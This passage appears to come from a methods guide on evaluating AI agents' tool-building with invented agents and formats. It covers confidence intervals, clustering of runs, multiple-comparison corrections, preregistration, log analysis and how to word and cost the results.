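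No single row of the table identifies construction. Three of its predictions match those of at least one rival explanation, "perhaps" fits any result, and "a few more" is hard to distinguish from no change with only 40 runs. The evaluator therefore has to eliminate the rivals, using the labels to rule out retrieval, the ban on running code to rule out trial and error, and the withheld file to rule out cueing. This process would not rule out an explanation missing from the table.

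### Three invented agents

Agents A, B and C take the whole test. The first ten rows give the number of runs out of 40.

| Condition | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight records, neutral prompt | Wrote a decoder | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| One record, neutral prompt | Wrote a decoder | 6 | 5 | 37 |
| Eight records, suggestive prompt | Wrote a decoder | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| One record, suggestive prompt | Wrote a decoder | 9 | 8 | 39 |
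| Published format | Decoder worked | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| New label, published layout | Decoder worked | 35 | 21 | 33 |
| Published label, invented layout | Decoder worked | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| Invented format | Decoder worked | 30 | 13 | 29 |
| Invented format, running code allowed | Decoder worked | 36 | 19 | 35 |
| Invented format, file withheld | Decoder worked | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second series, own library | Average steps | 13 | 31 | 23 |
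| Second series, no library | Average steps | 28 | 43 | 26 |
| Second series, another agent's library | Average steps | 31 (B's) | 13 (A's) | 23 (A's) |

Agent A wrote a decoder in 85% of runs when it needed one and 15% when it did not. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for each rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

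The interval is 71% to 93% for 34 of 40 runs and 7% to 29% for 6 of 40. The rates differ by 70 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 50 to 81. A fixed habit of building can't explain a difference that large.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works badly with small samples. If all 40 runs succeeded, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 91%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the familiar formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

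A's decoders worked about as often with arbitrary labels as with the published ones, and most worked without a test run. Of the five explanations, construction best accounts for them.

Agent B had the highest score on the published formats, so an evaluator who measured only that pass rate would have ranked it first. It also built tools mainly when it needed them. But when the published formats were given a new label, its successes fell from 37 to 21, and on the invented layouts it succeeded 13 times with an arbitrary label and only 4 times with the published one. B seems to write the decoder it remembers for a label even when the bytes don't fit. It can also work without a remembered decoder, since it decoded 13 invented formats without running any code. With A's library, it needed as few steps as A did, so its weakness is in making decoders, not in using them.

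Agent C's decoders were almost as good as A's, but it wrote one for nearly every single record, which took 7 extra steps each time. It also used nearly as many steps with a library as without one. This suggests that C builds decoders out of habit, even though it can build them well. Before calling the habit wasteful, the evaluator should check whether C often made mistakes when decoding by hand in the pilot, which would have given it a good reason to write a script.

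### Formats, runs and models

The Wilson interval assumes that the 40 runs are independent. This is a fair approximation here because each run used a different format, although the same procedure generated all the invented formats. Running eight formats five times each would have provided much less information, because an agent that fails on a format once will often fail on it again.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike such runs are. It is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. A pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, found a value of 0.48. With *m* runs per format and a correlation of ρ, the evaluator can estimate the effective number of runs by dividing the total by

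1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With five runs per format, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, so the 40 runs provide about as much information as 14 independent runs. This widens the interval for 34 successes from 71–93% to about 59–96%. A's two building rates would still be clearly different, but many smaller differences would no longer be clear.

Real evaluations have the same problem. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models on fifteen tasks, five times each, and found that intervals based on individual attempts were typically about 1.5 times too narrow. It used a *cluster bootstrap* instead, which repeatedly draws tasks at random, keeps all the attempts on each task together, and measures how much the result varies. For code written in a single reply, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates that repetition can shrink intervals by at most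 23%, and recommends using most of the budget for more problems.

Whether repeated runs help also depends on the claim. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time and solved 10 every time, so the result varied on only 35. The repeats therefore gave a very precise measure of its total on those 128 tasks, but far less information about how it would do on other tasks.

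Running each format only once has a drawback too, because Agent A's 75% on the invented formats could mean either that it always decodes three-quarters of them or that it has a 75% chance with each. In the second case, its chance of decoding the same format correctly five times in a row would be only about 24%. Researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that evaluators should measure this consistency, and they run every task five times. A reasonable compromise is to test all 40 formats once and repeat ten of them.

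All the runs come from one model, however many there are, so they resemble repeated trials with a single crow. Trials with Betty alone can establish what she does, but not what crows do in general. *Within-subject designs*, which compare each subject with itself, can work with as few as two animals, according to *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*. The combined test uses this design, since A meets the same formats under different labels. It supports claims about A in its current harness. A claim about language models in general would need many models, and those from one developer may be as similar as siblings.

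Random seeds, which start a run's random choices from different points, don't create new subjects either. In the EvolveTool-Bench experiment in *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), results were so similar across the three seeds that each method's 24 sessions counted as between 8 and 24 independent ones. The experiment could reliably detect only differences in task completion of at least about 8 to 13 percentage points.

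### Several comparisons at once

The evaluator wants to make six comparisons for each agent: need, prompt, loss of the label, a misleading label, running code, and the library. If none of these made a difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

For example, suppose that in the misleading-label comparison, Agent B decoded ten of the invented layouts only with the arbitrary label and one only with the published label. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.012. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest available, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here six, which gives 0.0083. Since 0.012 is above this threshold, the result would not be significant after correction.

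Holm's version is less strict and still limits the overall risk of a false positive to 5%. It ranks the results and compares the smallest probability with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. B's results for need and for loss of the label have much smaller probabilities, so the result for the misleading label ranks third or later. Its threshold is therefore at least 0.0125, and it just passes. *ClawsBench* uses this method separately for each of its research questions. A result that depends on the choice of correction is worth repeating with new formats.

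Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had a similar case. One of their three planned comparisons had a p-value of 0.044, which would have been significant by itself. After correction it was 0.133, and they presented the difference only as a hypothesis for a larger study.

### A warning from animal research

Studies of animal minds often use only a few subjects, and other laboratories seldom repeat them. Farrar and colleagues asked researchers in the field how many of 100 typical studies in their own area would replicate with new animals and the same sample size. The average estimate was about 65. Nearly three-quarters thought that some other areas of the field would face a replication crisis if researchers tried to repeat most studies, and a similar share said that their own area had too few replications.

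These are opinions from the fifth of invited researchers who replied, so the true replication rate could be higher or lower. But the respondents also described what distorts the published record. They often left studies unpublished because the results were negative or inconclusive, and several said journals rejected negative results. Most thought other researchers at least sometimes used questionable practices, such as running many analyses and reporting only the significant ones.

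Evaluators of AI agents face the same temptations as animal researchers but have less justification for giving in to them, since testing 40 more formats may take an afternoon, whereas finding 40 more crows could take years. But evaluators can just as easily try six prompts and report only the one that worked.

### Plans and logs

*Preregistration* means writing down the design and analysis before collecting data, which makes selective reporting harder. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK, the US and the EU, calls it best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network also wants evaluators to draft and review the report before they start working with the model. For the combined test, the plan should fix the six comparisons, the correction, the number of formats and the rule for deciding that a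 decoder works. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy fixed their comparisons in advance and published them with their data.

The Network also advises evaluators to develop prompts on different items from those in the final test. The evaluator could try both prompts on a few spare formats and then keep the prompts fixed. In this document, the Network doesn't cover agent evaluations in detail, but it says many of the practices apply to them and refers readers to an example protocol by the evaluation organisation METR. Draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, do include agent systems, as described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

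The scores should be published with logs of what the agent did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined logs from an airline customer service benchmark and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led evaluators to underestimate agents by nearly 50% on a measure that requires five successes in five attempts.

The evaluator also needs a plan for reading the logs. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other bodies, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend turning a broad question into specific signals. For example, "Did the agent recall the decoder?" could become "Did it name the published format, or include a field that the file lacks?" In their example, the team searched for words such as "sorry" to find refusals, but missed those phrased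 in other ways. Similarly, an agent can recall a format without naming it. Dubois and colleagues add that browsing logs can suggest a pattern but not establish it, so the evaluator must still count the signals across all the runs.

Publishing everything would spoil the test, because later models could train on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends withholding part of any test set. An evaluator could publish the plan, the scores and the logs for half the formats, and generate new formats for the next model.

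### Wording the result

A capability report on agent A could read:

With eight records to decode, the agent wrote a decoder in 34 of 40 runs (85%, 95% interval 71–93%). With one record, it did so in 6 of 40 (15%, 7–29%). When told to write a decoder without running it, it succeeded with 36 of 40 published formats and 30 of 40 invented ones. Replacing the published labels made no detectable difference (36 and 35 successes), but a loss of up to about 17 percentage points is still possible. The results suggest that the agent works out most layouts from the file. They apply to this model and harness, and to simple binary files.

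The report should also give the model version, the date, both prompts, the number of steps allowed and any link between the evaluator and the developer. It includes the sentence about labels because readers can easily misread "no detectable difference" as "no difference". Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many formats.

"The agent invents tools" would be too broad, since the test covers only one kind of tool, and "the agent understands binary formats" would turn a result about behaviour into a claim about the mechanism. Animal researchers sometimes use the word "functional" to mark the distinction between behaviour and mechanism. Adult meerkats give injured prey to pups too young to hunt, and researchers call this functional teaching because nobody knows whether the adults have any idea what the pups know. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* suggests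 the same usage for language models. "Functional tool innovation" would be accurate for A, but readers may overlook the adjective, so a plain description of what the agent did is safer.

The report should describe agent B's success as heavily dependent on familiar labels, without claiming that B can't decode new formats. It should describe agent C as writing decoders whether or not they save steps, and include C's success rate separately so that readers don't take the habit as a sign of poor ability.

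### What the test costs

At a hypothetical price of $2 per run, the full test costs $1,040, 13 times as much as the $80 for a single pass rate from 40 runs. Paying people to prepare 40 pairs of formats, write a correct decoder for each and check the scoring will probably cost more than the runs. Logs add little to the cost, since Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report that recording each task takes milliseconds, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that analysing logs costs far less than further runs.

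Few evaluators will need every condition. The four transfer conditions, at 160 runs, are enough to test whether an agent relies on remembered formats. Eighty runs, some with one record and some with eight, are enough to test whether it builds a tool only when doing so is worthwhile. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent can decode unfamiliar files can give it the invented formats, let it run its code, and report a single pass rate.
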